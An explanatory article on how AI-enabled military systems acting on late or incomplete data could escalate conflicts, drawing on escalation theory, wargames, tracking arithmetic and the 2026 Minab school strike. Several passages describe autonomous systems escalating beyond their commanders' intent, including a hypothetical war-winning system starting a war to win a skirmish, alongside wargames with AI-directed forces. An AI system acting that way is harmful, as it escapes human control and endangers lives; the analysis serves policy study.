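# Escalation risk when AI-enabled military systems act on late or incomplete information

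## What the risk is and the terms used to describe it

Escalation risk from military artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that a weapon, vehicle or advisory program that relies on AI will help turn a contained dispute into a wider or more violent one. This can happen without a malfunction or any intent to escalate. A system may act on a location that was correct half an hour ago, or an officer may approve a shot based on incomplete information. The other side cannot see that the data was bad, and may well think that senior leaders ordered the action.

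Cold War strategists built most of the theory of escalation around the fear of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The newer element is the number of uncrewed systems, which are vehicles with nobody aboard, steered by software or by a person at a distance. *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026), from the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, reports that the US Navy's fleet of small uncrewed surface vessels grew from four to hundreds during 2025, and that such vessels struck targets inside Iran in 2026. Drones had been involved in escalatory incidents well before that. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists cases in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

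### Escalation: deliberate, inadvertent, accidental

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force. Violence can grow a great deal without being an escalation in this sense. The American submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping in the Second World War went from near insignificance to wrecking Japan's economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the war. A conflict can also escalate with little added violence if one side regards the change as significant. In 1995, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target in western Bosnia simply because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before, took them for a major step up.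 Strategists call the line that the planners crossed a threshold, and in this case only the other side perceived it.

Deliberate escalation occurs when a state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage or send a signal. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately does something that it does not expect the other side to see as escalatory. In late 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. American leaders thought Chinese intervention unlikely, but Chinese leaders found the advance intolerable and sent in their army, and two more years of attrition followed. Chinese leaders had tried to warn the Americans, but too subtly, and did not realise that the Americans had missed the warning.

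Accidental escalation starts with an event that no responsible authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

AI produces cases that are hard to classify under these terms. As CNAS points out, an autonomous system may follow its programming exactly and still do something that its commander would never have wanted from a sailor in the same situation. That is accidental escalation, because no responsible authority intended the act. A strike that an officer orders because a faulty program has supplied a false report is harder to classify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats bad information from AI systems as a route to inadvertent escalation, but *Dangerous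 Thresholds* classes attacks on misidentified targets as accidental and finds that retaliation after a false report of an attack also resembles an accident. A workable test is to call the escalation accidental if the person was wrong about the facts, such as what the target was or whether an attack had happened, and inadvertent if the person had the facts right but misjudged how the other side would take the act.

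The distinction between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation matters because the remedies differ. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because the side that escalates inadvertently does not realize it has a choice to make. The remedy in that case is explanation, and sometimes a confidence-building measure, which is an agreed practice between rivals, such as notification, that makes misreading less likely. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an example. To prevent accidents, forces rely on reliable equipment, training and rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use weapons.

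A mistaken strike may kill people and may be unlawful, but whether it escalates the conflict depends on how the other side interprets it and responds. The other side may accept an apology, or it may conclude that the strike was policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could bring about catastrophe, lists the fact that errors can look deliberate as a standing feature of military life. History is fairly reassuring about the largest outcomes. CNAS (2024) finds that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. The political scientist Scott Sagan documented a series of accidents with American nuclear forces during the Cold War, none of which got out of control. But escalation also includes events well short of an unauthorised war, such as a retaliatory raid or a second sinking. In most of that history,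 too, a person at the point of contact could decide to hold fire, so the record is evidence about the restraint of leaders and crews and has little bearing on what happens when software takes the crew's place.

### From sensor to weapon

A chain of steps connects an event at sea to the launch of a weapon. A sensor, such as a radar, camera or sonar, detects an object. Software combines successive detections into a track, which is a system's running record of one object's estimated position, movement and identity. Identity is usually the least certain of these, because radar measures range and bearing directly, while nationality and purpose have to come from other sources, such as a radio signal, a flight plan or a visual sighting. A report then carries the track to another ship or to headquarters, where a person or a program weighs it against orders and decides whether to watch, warn, move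 away, ask for guidance or fire. If the decision is to fire and the weapon has its own seeker, it repeats a shorter version of these steps in flight.

Information can fail along this path because it arrives late. Information age measures this lateness as the time between an observation and the moment someone acts on it. It includes every delay on the way, including the minutes a message spends waiting for a link or sitting unread. Old information can mislead because it was once true, and on many displays a stale symbol looks just like a fresh one. An old position gives only an area of uncertainty, which is where the object may now be, given its last known position, its possible speed and the information age. That area widens until someone sees the object again.

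Information can also be incomplete. A track may include speed and course but no identity, or a report may leave out a detail that would have changed the decision, such as a distress call. Gaps are harder to notice than errors because an empty patch of sea on a screen may mean either that a sensor searched the area and found nothing or that no sensor covered it.

The remaining failure is that the unit itself may not be where command believes it is. A current, a navigation fault or interference with satellite positioning can each cause this. Even if every other report is current and complete, command will then send orders suited to a different location. Rules of engagement often depend on location, so the unit may have permissions that do not apply where it actually is. If the unit is also mistaken about its own position, it will report its contacts in the wrong places. A radar measures where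 an object lies relative to the ship, and software adds the ship's own position to place the object on the chart. A ship whose recorded position is wrong by five miles will therefore report every contact five miles from its true location, and another ship that has plotted the same contacts correctly may count them twice.

### Why links fail

Any step that runs between two places needs a link, and military links fail for many reasons. An opponent can jam them by transmitting noise on the same frequencies until the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth also block many radio signals. An antenna 10 metres above the water and another at 30 metres lose direct contact at roughly 19 nautical miles. Beyond that, the signal needs to be relayed by an aircraft, another ship or a satellite. In October 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, cited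 distance as an objection to taking Ukraine's success with drones as a model. In Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, he points to the 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific that American systems would have to cross.

A force sometimes cuts its own communications link to stay hidden. A ship that transmits reveals its position to anyone with a direction finder, so commanders order radio silence. A ship under this order may hear its headquarters but be unable to answer.

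Military networks can become overloaded without any enemy action. In April 2025 the US Navy tested uncrewed boats and flying drones together in California, and the Starlink satellite network struggled to maintain a solid connection because controlling several vehicles at once used so much data. *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, cites internal Navy documents that describe the problem. Four months later, a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed vessels floating off the same coast for almost an hour. There was no fighting, so the outage only caused a delay. It shows how a single fault can cut off a whole group of vessels at once, which is a different problem from losing them one by one.

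A supplier can also change the terms of its service. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starlink connection at high speed, and an adviser to the Ukrainian president said that the armed forces had received no warning, according to *Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026). One corps in the south-east found that links could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. Elon Musk, who runs Starlink's owner, SpaceX, acknowledged throttling the civilian service but maintained that the US government controlled any change to the military version, Starshield. President Trump denied making the decision, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine Disputes Elon Musk's Claim That Its Military Violated Starlink's Terms* (2026). Ukraine intercepted about 74% of Russian jet-powered drones during the restrictions, down from 77%, according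 to figures from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, cited in Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026). A three-point fall over ten days, when the raids also varied, is weak evidence of how much the lost links harmed Ukraine's defences, and it concerns air defence rather than escalation. NATO members were still looking for alternatives by December, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*.

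All of these causes can look alike to the operator at first, because in each case the screen stops updating. The operator cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is jamming, which may be the start of an attack, or a network outage, which is a nuisance.

### Who decides, and where in the chain

The effect of a broken link depends on where the decision is made. In a remotely operated system, the sensor and the weapon are on the vehicle, but a person at the other end of the link makes the decisions. If the link fails, the sensor can still work and the weapon could still fire, but nobody is there to decide. Most of Ukraine's naval drones work this way. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* explains that the United States has a more ambitious aim and wants boats that move in swarms without human command. Links inside a vessel can also fail. In one test off California,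 a boat stalled and another ran into its side and vaulted over the deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the causes included human error and breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US Defense Department defines it in nearly the same words, though governments and campaigners dispute which systems the term should cover. The whole chain from sensor to weapon can run on the vehicle. A person still makes a decision, but does so earlier, when writing the instructions and switching the system on. That decision rests on what the person knew then. CNAS contrasts this with a human captain, who can make sense of vague guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start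 a war", whereas software applies its rules whether or not they still suit the situation.

Many vehicles fall between these two descriptions. A boat may be under remote control while the link holds and run on software afterwards. Its lost-link behaviour is what its designers have programmed it to do when the connection to its operator fails, such as turning for home, circling or continuing the mission. Whether it may also shoot depends on predelegation, the authority to use force that a commander grants in advance in case the unit cannot reach command. Crewed ships have long operated under this kind of authority.

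A decision-support system is software, with no weapon attached, that gathers information, ranks it or recommends actions while a person formally decides. It comes between the track and the decision, and shapes what the person sees. Some of these tools now contain a large language model, an AI model trained to produce text, which can summarise reports and propose courses of action. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a battle-planning product from the American software company Palantir, as presented in a promotional video. Having a person make the final decision is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. CNAS also argues that advisory algorithms could speed up war much as autonomous weapons could, because each side would feel pressed to decide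 as fast as its rival's software allows.

### A fictional encounter

An invented case involving an armed uncrewed patrol vessel operating away from its fleet brings these difficulties together. The setting is plausible. In October 2026 the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts were under way in the Pacific with an uncrewed surface vessel too large to stow on a ship, the first such deployment, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The Navy has not disclosed what that vessel carries. Recent pictures suggest it is the prototype *Seahawk*, which its builder delivered unarmed in 2021, but the acting Navy secretary invited his audience to imagine "having more guns out there".

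The facts of the invented case are these:

- The patrol vessel has drifted outside its assigned area.
- The last fleet report aboard is 20 minutes old.
- The vessel's satellite link is intermittent.
- The vessel has come upon a foreign frigate that nobody planning the patrol expected.
- An unidentified aircraft is approaching at 480 knots from 40 nautical miles away.

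## Tracing how an unexpected encounter could escalate

At 480 knots, the aircraft covers eight nautical miles a minute, so it will reach the patrol vessel, 40 nautical miles away, in five minutes. The fleet report aboard the vessel is 20 minutes old. If the aircraft has held its speed, it was 200 nautical miles away when the fleet sent the report, so nobody had any reason to mention it.

One way to trace how this encounter could lead to a wider fight is to list, minute by minute, what each side knows, what it does, and how much of that the other side can see. Suppose the aircraft is a jet patrol plane that the frigate's captain has called in to look at an unidentified armed vessel with nobody on deck. Suppose also that the vessel's software still places it inside its assigned area, where its orders allow it to warn off intruders. The events in the table could then follow without any fault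 beyond the drift and the poor link, and without hostile intent on either side.

| Step | What delay changes | Where a pause could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The software classes the frigate as an intruder and the aircraft as part of the same approach. | The fleet report is too old to cover either of them, and the failing link holds up a newer one. | The vessel marks both contacts as unknown and moves away while it tries to reach the fleet. |
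| The vessel turns toward the aircraft and, as a warning, switches on the radar that guides its weapons. | The operator learns about the radar too late to switch it off. | The radar stays off until an operator approves the warning. |
| The frigate's captain sees what looks like preparation for a shot at his aircraft. | He calls by radio, but the operator cannot answer in time. | He orders the aircraft to turn back, or hears an automatic broadcast that the vessel is uncrewed and leaving. |
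| The frigate jams the vessel and then fires on it. | Jamming cuts what was left of the link, so no correction from the fleet can get through. | The captain gives a warning and waits a fixed time to see whether the vessel moves off. |
| A fragment of the vessel's log reaches the fleet, and then national leaders. | Leaders read about the first exchange after the second has begun. | Leaders ask what time the report describes, and order nearby units to hold until a newer one arrives. |

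In the last row, a local clash becomes a matter between governments, and delay is hardest to notice. A report that the frigate opened fire is true, but it may leave out the radar, and a helicopter from the fleet may already have attacked the frigate by the time a minister reads it. If leaders then approve a strike as a measured response to one attack, the other side will see it as a second attack, after the helicopter's.

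The chain combines inadvertent and accidental escalation. The vessel's use of radar as a warning was inadvertent escalation, because whoever programmed it misjudged how a captain would interpret the signal. The captain's shot was accidental escalation, because he wrongly believed an attack was under way. Better information about the encounter might have stopped him, but it would not have helped the programmer, who needed to know how foreign captains interpret radar.

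Pausing is also risky. If the aircraft really is attacking, the vessel has only five minutes and may sink while backing away.

### Why a defensive move can look like an attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

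A simplified calculation shows how fear of attack can lead a captain to fire first. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the other side is about to fire, *L* his loss if the other side hits him first, and *F* his loss if he starts the fight himself. His expected loss is *p* × *L* if he holds fire and *F* if he fires, so he does better to hold as long as *p* is below *F*/*L*. If *L* is 10 and *F* is 4, he should hold until he thinks an attack is 40% likely. But his estimate depends on the other side's. Once he suspects that they may fire out of fear of him, his estimate rises, and theirs rises too if they guess what he is thinking.

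Late information is dangerous here because it keeps *p* high. A radio reply could lower it within seconds, but if the link is down, each side is left with its first guess. Schelling sought a remedy in reducing the advantage of shooting first. If a ship can take a hit and still fight, *L* falls toward *F*, and the captain can hold fire until he is nearly certain.

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) how a conventional war might turn nuclear without anyone planning it. He worried, for example, that an ordinary naval campaign could threaten the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. He gave three causes. The security dilemma means that steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The fog of war, an idea from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, is the confusion of any fighting.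 Offensive doctrine is a preference for striking early and deep, which gives the other side less time and more to fear.

James Johnson, a lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, applies these causes to AI in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that AI worsens the security dilemma by speeding up action and reaction, which leaves fewer options and less time to de-escalate. He says it also adds to the fog of war because more people can now produce convincing false reports. It complicates offensive doctrine because rivals have not agreed how serious an attack by an AI-enabled weapon is compared with older kinds of attack. Such weapons may also threaten command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

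The first two points readily apply to the patrol vessel. The third matters only if the vessel has drifted close to something vital to its owner's rival, such as a missile submarine. Johnson's evidence is weaker than his theory. He concedes that the effect of new disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis is "empirically untested". His main recent case is the 2019 clash between India and Pakistan, where he blames false stories on social media for inflaming the mood before India retaliated, though a terrorist attack in Kashmir had already created pressure to retaliate.

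CSET adds a route to escalation that involves a deliberate choice. If a government discovers that someone has tampered with one of its AI systems, it may no longer know which of its weapons it can rely on. If it also thinks war is close, it may decide to strike while it still can. This is the fear Schelling described, except that the government is now unsure of its own equipment as well as the enemy.

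### Two automated systems facing each other

The captain of the hypothetical frigate can hesitate. If software controlled the defences on both sides, each system could respond to the other's last move before a person had finished reading about it. Suppose that each navy programs its vessels to go one level of readiness above whatever the opponent shows. This rule is sensible if the opponent's readiness stays the same, but when both navies follow it, both vessels reach the top level within a few steps, even though nothing new has happened.

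Some writers call the result a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on the American stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9%, much of it within minutes, and roughly $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared. After a large sale of futures contracts, high-frequency trading algorithms rapidly passed the contracts back and forth as prices fell. Selling in a falling market can be rational for each trader even when it ruins them all. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, predicts the same problem with a military system designed to maximise the chance of winning. Such a system may treat escalation as the best next move and start a war in order to win a skirmish.

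The crash supports the case for pauses better than most accounts suggest. According to the American market regulators' report, an automatic five-second halt in one futures market let buyers return, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later added "circuit breakers" that stop trading in a single share when its price moves too fast.

An exchange can halt everyone who trades on it, but nobody has that power over two navies, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges. The Center proposes a treaty in which governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. Every AI system would scale back its attacks when the measure rose too quickly, while sensors would keep running so that commanders could follow events. An aggressor might stay just under the limit and take what it wanted, and the Center accepts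 that defenders could suffer short-term defeats. It is hard to see why a government would agree to that, or how it would check the other side's software. A navy can still install a circuit breaker in its own vessels, but this will stop only its own attacks.

The analogy also fails for reasons unrelated to authority. Exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades of that afternoon, but no one can reverse the sinking of a ship. On the other hand, trading algorithms share one set of prices and act on them in fractions of a second, whereas ships have to move, missiles take time to arrive and ammunition runs out. A wider war also needs orders from people who were not at the scene. The flash crash is therefore a better guide to the first minute or two of an encounter than to the days that follow. An article from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that unintended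 escalation is made more likely by the very lack of a framework for judging how rival autonomous weapons interact.

### What players did in wargames

Wargames offer some evidence of how people behave in crises that have not happened. A writer in War on the Rocks points out that players bring professional habits and fears they might never mention in an interview. But players also know that nobody will die, so they may act differently than they would in a real crisis.

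*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports on a game set in a future East Asia in which China, the United States and its allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo describes the moves. During an exercise, the United States and Japan switched the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American players because they saw no point in it. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. The allies sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their autonomous aircraft.

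Up to that point, nobody in the game had died. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at the allied fleets around the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim, and the fleets withdrew with casualties. When play stopped, the American side was considering attacking China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves suggests that speed was only part of the cause. The Americans could not work out what the blockade was for, and attacks on machines probably seemed to the Chinese side to have few consequences until they drew in forces that killed people. The RAND researchers also distinguished between who decides and who is in danger. They judged escalation least likely where people decide and machines are at the front, which was roughly how the allies fought,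 and most likely where machines decide and people are at the front, which was closer to the Chinese arrangement. The drawback of the safer arrangement was that it left the allies reacting to China's moves. But this was one game, and each arrangement belonged to one side, so the result can't show whether the arrangement or the players' strategy made the difference.

The Hoover Institution's crisis games have a stronger design. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes games played by 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a standoff near the Taiwan Strait between a carrier group with a new AI-enabled weapon and a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. The researchers randomly told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had a lot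 of training or little, then asked them to recommend rules of engagement. In the next move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese vessels. The teams then had to respond to a China that was trying either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

China's posture had a detectable effect on what teams recommended, but the accuracy of the weapon and the training of its crew did not. With about a dozen teams for each combination of accuracy and training, the game could have missed a modest effect, so the result does not show that players ignore reliability. The effect of China's posture does suggest that what the other side seems to want matters a great deal after an accident, which is what a late report conveys least well. Lamparth and colleagues did not test the effect of late reports. They told every team plainly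 that the weapon had not worked as intended, whereas the officers in the invented encounter would have to find that out. They also scripted China's behaviour, so no Chinese team had to decide whether to believe that the incident was an accident.

Other recent games have mostly addressed different questions. According to Breaking Defense (2024), experts in a game run by CNAS and Hoover examined collisions between uncrewed systems and concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China rejected or violated them. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game of December 2024 in which the human team repeatedly escalated while an AI team played defensively. This result is a reason not to assume that people are more cautious than AI, but League and Dawson (2026), who ran a wargame with AI players, write in *Where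 Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the answer to their title's question is still unknown. Garlauskas (2026), in *Aquatic Tiger*, found long-range submarine drones useful but not decisive in a fight over Taiwan. The main findings of that game concern military value and help little in understanding escalation.

### The case that uncrewed systems lower the risk

Many officers and scholars think this worry is misplaced. Their basic argument, as given in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, is that these systems keep military personnel out of danger and so do not cause escalation. Their best evidence concerns what happens after a state loses a machine.

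In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 participants who had military experience. Each team of three to five people had 30 minutes to plan the American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally. The teams' briefings differed only in the aircraft lost, which was a Predator drone for four teams and a plane with four people aboard for the other three. All three teams that lost the crewed plane proposed a military strike, and none of the drone teams did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one drone team agreed. Players who had lost a crew talked about retaliation and bringing the bodies home, and two of their teams sent forces into Katunia to recover them.

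Seven games is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three whose crews had died is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers on a similar scenario. They also favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot had survived. He also cites Russia's real-world responses to Turkey in 2015, when it ignored the destruction of a drone but retaliated after Turkey shot down a jet the following month.

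This is good evidence about the branch in which the frigate sinks the patrol vessel. The fleet will probably feel less pressure to retaliate than if sailors had died. But it is no evidence about the branch in which the vessel shoots down the patrol plane and kills its crew. The drone in the game was unarmed and flown remotely by a person, so the players never had to answer for something a machine had done. They also knew who had shot at what. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring a harsher response, which is close to what happened in RAND's game.

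Making losses less serious may also make incidents more common. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found support for the idea that leaders are more willing to shoot at a drone if they expect no retaliation. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, accepts that drones make conflict more frequent while making each incident less likely to escalate. A report by Boston University's Pardee School on a talk he gave there, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, describes the increase in frequency as moral hazard. Whether the total risk falls depends on the size of each effect, and nobody has good figures for either. If each incident became half as likely to escalate but incidents became three times as common, the total risk would rise by half.

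*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a 2023 dissertation that RAND published in 2026, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It uses a mathematical model of two major powers in dispute over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's prospects, lowering the economic cost of fighting and raising its political benefits, although none of these effects is certain. The argument concerns a government that chooses war deliberately, so it counts against the claim that such weapons are stabilising in general but does not contradict Lin-Greenberg's finding about a single lost drone.

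Supporters of uncrewed systems also point out that a machine need not fire to save itself. In the calculation from Schelling, taking the crew off a vessel lowers *L*. If *L* drops from 10 to 5 while *F* stays at 4, the vessel's owner can hold fire until an attack looks 80% likely, instead of 40%. The owner can even forbid the vessel to fire in its own defence. This seems to be the strongest reason for optimism, but the frigate still has a crew, so its captain has as much to lose as before, and he may not know that the vessel will hold its fire. The owner may also want the vessel to defend itself rather than let a rival capture secret equipment. None of these games tested the argument, because Lin-Greenberg's aircraft was unarmed and already lost when play began, and the AI weapon in the Hoover game protected a crewed carrier group.

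Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If software identifies the approaching aircraft in 20 seconds and a staff would have needed three minutes, a commander with five minutes to spare has four minutes and 40 seconds left to decide instead of two. This helps only if the data is current and the commander uses the extra time to think. Quick analysis cannot update a fleet report that is already 20 minutes old, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's judgment instead of thinking for themselves. CSET recommends that AI answer narrow questions and people judge what an adversary intends. RAND's players saw fast systems contribute to escalation, but no second group faced the same crisis at a slower pace. To test whether faster analysis gives leaders more time, a researcher would have to give two sets of teams the same crisis,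 supply only one set with the faster analysis, and record whether those teams used the extra minutes to wait or shot sooner.

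## Finding out how old and incomplete the information is

The fleet report aboard the patrol vessel is 20 minutes old, but the sightings in it are older. Suppose a helicopter crew saw a merchant ship, and the fleet's staff then took 15 minutes to compile and send the report. The information age of that sighting is now 35 minutes. Anyone who goes by the time at the top of the message will think the sighting is only 20 minutes old and underestimate how far the merchant ship may have moved.

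An audit of the picture therefore has to go item by item. An officer, or a routine in the vessel's software, needs to establish when each observation took place, what sensor or person made it, when a separate observation last confirmed it, and whether reports that agree with each other share an origin. For the invented encounter, part of the audit might look like this:

| Item | Source and time | Last separate confirmation | What follows |
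|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel is inside its assigned area | Satellite navigation, now | Radar fix on an island, six hours ago | The position may be miles out, and so may any permission that depends on it |
| The frigate is five miles to the north | Own radar, two seconds ago | Own camera, four minutes ago | The position is good enough to steer by |
| The aircraft is closing at 480 knots | Own radar, two seconds ago | None | Speed and position are current, but there is no identity |
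| No friendly aircraft are nearby | Fleet report, based on flight plans from the morning | None | Nobody has looked |

The information in a single track can vary in age. For example, radar updates a frigate's position every few seconds, while its identity rests on one camera image from four minutes earlier. If the display shows one age for the whole track, it will usually be the age of the position, because the position updates most often.

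The claim that no friendly aircraft are nearby deserves the most suspicion. A sighting records where an object was at a particular time, but a report of empty sky goes out of date as soon as something fast enters the area, as the approaching aircraft now has.

Agreement between reports can also mislead if one report merely repeats another. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that an aircraft is hostile. The fleet then reports that it is hostile, and an allied destroyer reports the same. Each report is four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is not, so the first raises the chance to 80%. The second raises it to 94% if the destroyer's crew made their own observation, but should leave it at 80% if they were only passing on the fleet's report. Engineers call this kind of double counting data incest. The usual defence is to attach the original observer and time to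 every report and keep them attached as it passes between units. On Link 16, the data network that NATO forces use to share tracks, normally only one unit at a time reports a given object, which helps to limit duplicate reports.

### How data fusion can hide age

Data fusion software combines reports from several sensors into one picture. Between detections, it uses an object's last measured position, course and speed to estimate where the object is now, then corrects the estimate when the next detection comes in. With a radar that sweeps every few seconds, the gap between detections is too short to matter.

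When a sensor stops detecting an object, many systems keep moving its symbol along its last course for a while, as smoothly as they did when the sensor was tracking it. Suppose a sensor last saw a ship 20 minutes ago, heading north at 15 knots. The symbol is now five miles north of that point. If the ship turned round just after the sighting and kept its speed, it is five miles south of that point, and the display is wrong by ten miles.

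The information needed to prevent this mistake often exists. A common tracking method, the Kalman filter, calculates each position and its uncertainty, which grows until a new detection arrives. But a designer may leave the uncertainty off the screen to reduce clutter. Information can also be lost when one system passes a track to another. If the sender transmits a predicted position and the receiver labels it with its arrival time, a prediction based on a 20-minute-old sighting will look like a new observation.

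Fusion can also merge two objects into one track. When a radar detects something, the software has to determine whether it is a new object or one it is already tracking. It usually draws a boundary around each track's predicted position and assigns the detection to a track if it falls inside. The boundary has to widen as the time since the track's last update grows, which makes it easier for the wrong ship to fall inside.

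A slower merchant ship with a top speed of 15 knots could be anywhere within five miles of where it was last seen twenty minutes ago. Suppose the patrol vessel's radar now picks up the frigate four miles from that position, and the software mistakenly attaches it to the merchant ship's track. Every number on the track is up to date, including a position two seconds old, but the display identifies the frigate as the merchant ship. The real merchant ship no longer appears on the display.

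Tightening the boundary can reduce such mergers, but the software will then split one ship into two tracks more often, so a lone frigate may look like a pair. More frequent detections reduce both errors, as does a feature that distinguishes one ship from another, such as a radio identifier or a recognisable outline.

### Working out the area of uncertainty

A moving object could be anywhere in a circle around its last known position, with a radius equal to its speed multiplied by the age of the information. A 30-knot ship last seen 20 minutes ago is within 10 nautical miles of that position, an area of about 314 square nautical miles. After 60 minutes, the radius is 30 nautical miles and the area is about 2,827 square nautical miles. Tripling the age makes the area nine times as large because area depends on the square of the radius.

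| Object and top speed | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat, 10 knots | 0.8 miles | 3.3 miles | 10 miles |
| Warship, 30 knots | 2.5 miles | 10 miles | 30 miles |
| Aircraft, 480 knots | 40 miles | 160 miles | 480 miles |

The speed in the formula should be the fastest the object could go, even if it was moving slowly when last seen. A warship moving at six knots can reach 30 within a few minutes. The resulting circle marks the outer limit of where the ship could be, and the ship is probably well inside it. Coastlines and shoals rule out parts of the circle, as does a radar sweep that finds nothing, provided the radar could have detected the ship there.

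A unit's error about its own position adds to the uncertainty about how far away a reported ship is. If the patrol vessel's recorded position may be wrong by five miles, it should add those five miles to the ten when estimating its distance from the warship in the fleet report. The radius becomes 15 miles and the area about 707 square miles, more than twice as large. Simple addition assumes that both errors point in the worst direction. For two independent errors, engineers often take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 11.2 miles here. That is a fair typical figure, but a decision about weapons should use the more cautious 15 miles. The vessel does not need this correction for a ship on its own radar.

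The same arithmetic shows how long an identity from an old report can safely be applied to a new detection. Suppose the report placed a merchant ship with a top speed of 15 knots 12 miles from a warship with a top speed of 30. The circles of their possible positions grow toward each other at a combined 45 knots and touch after 16 minutes. Until then, if no third ship is nearby, a radar contact inside one circle must be that circle's ship. After that, a contact where the circles overlap could be either ship. The patrol vessel's report is 20 minutes old, so it is no longer always enough to tell which ship is which.

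### The school at Minab

A building does not move, so its area of uncertainty stays at zero as its record ages, but its use can change. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to every detailed account so far, the United States fired them, and US records still listed the building as part of a naval base.

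Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials. On 11 March, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times story by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, described the preliminary findings of a military inquiry. Reuters had two sources of its own for the use of outdated intelligence, and a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) separately confirmed that the inquiry pointed to an American strike. CNN also had two sources, in a story that KSL ran as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from choosing a target to hitting it.

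The school building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Barnes and colleagues found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies data on targets, kept labelling the building as military. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, used that data to draw up the coordinates. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery from another agency. The people briefed on the inquiry could not yet say why nobody had done so.

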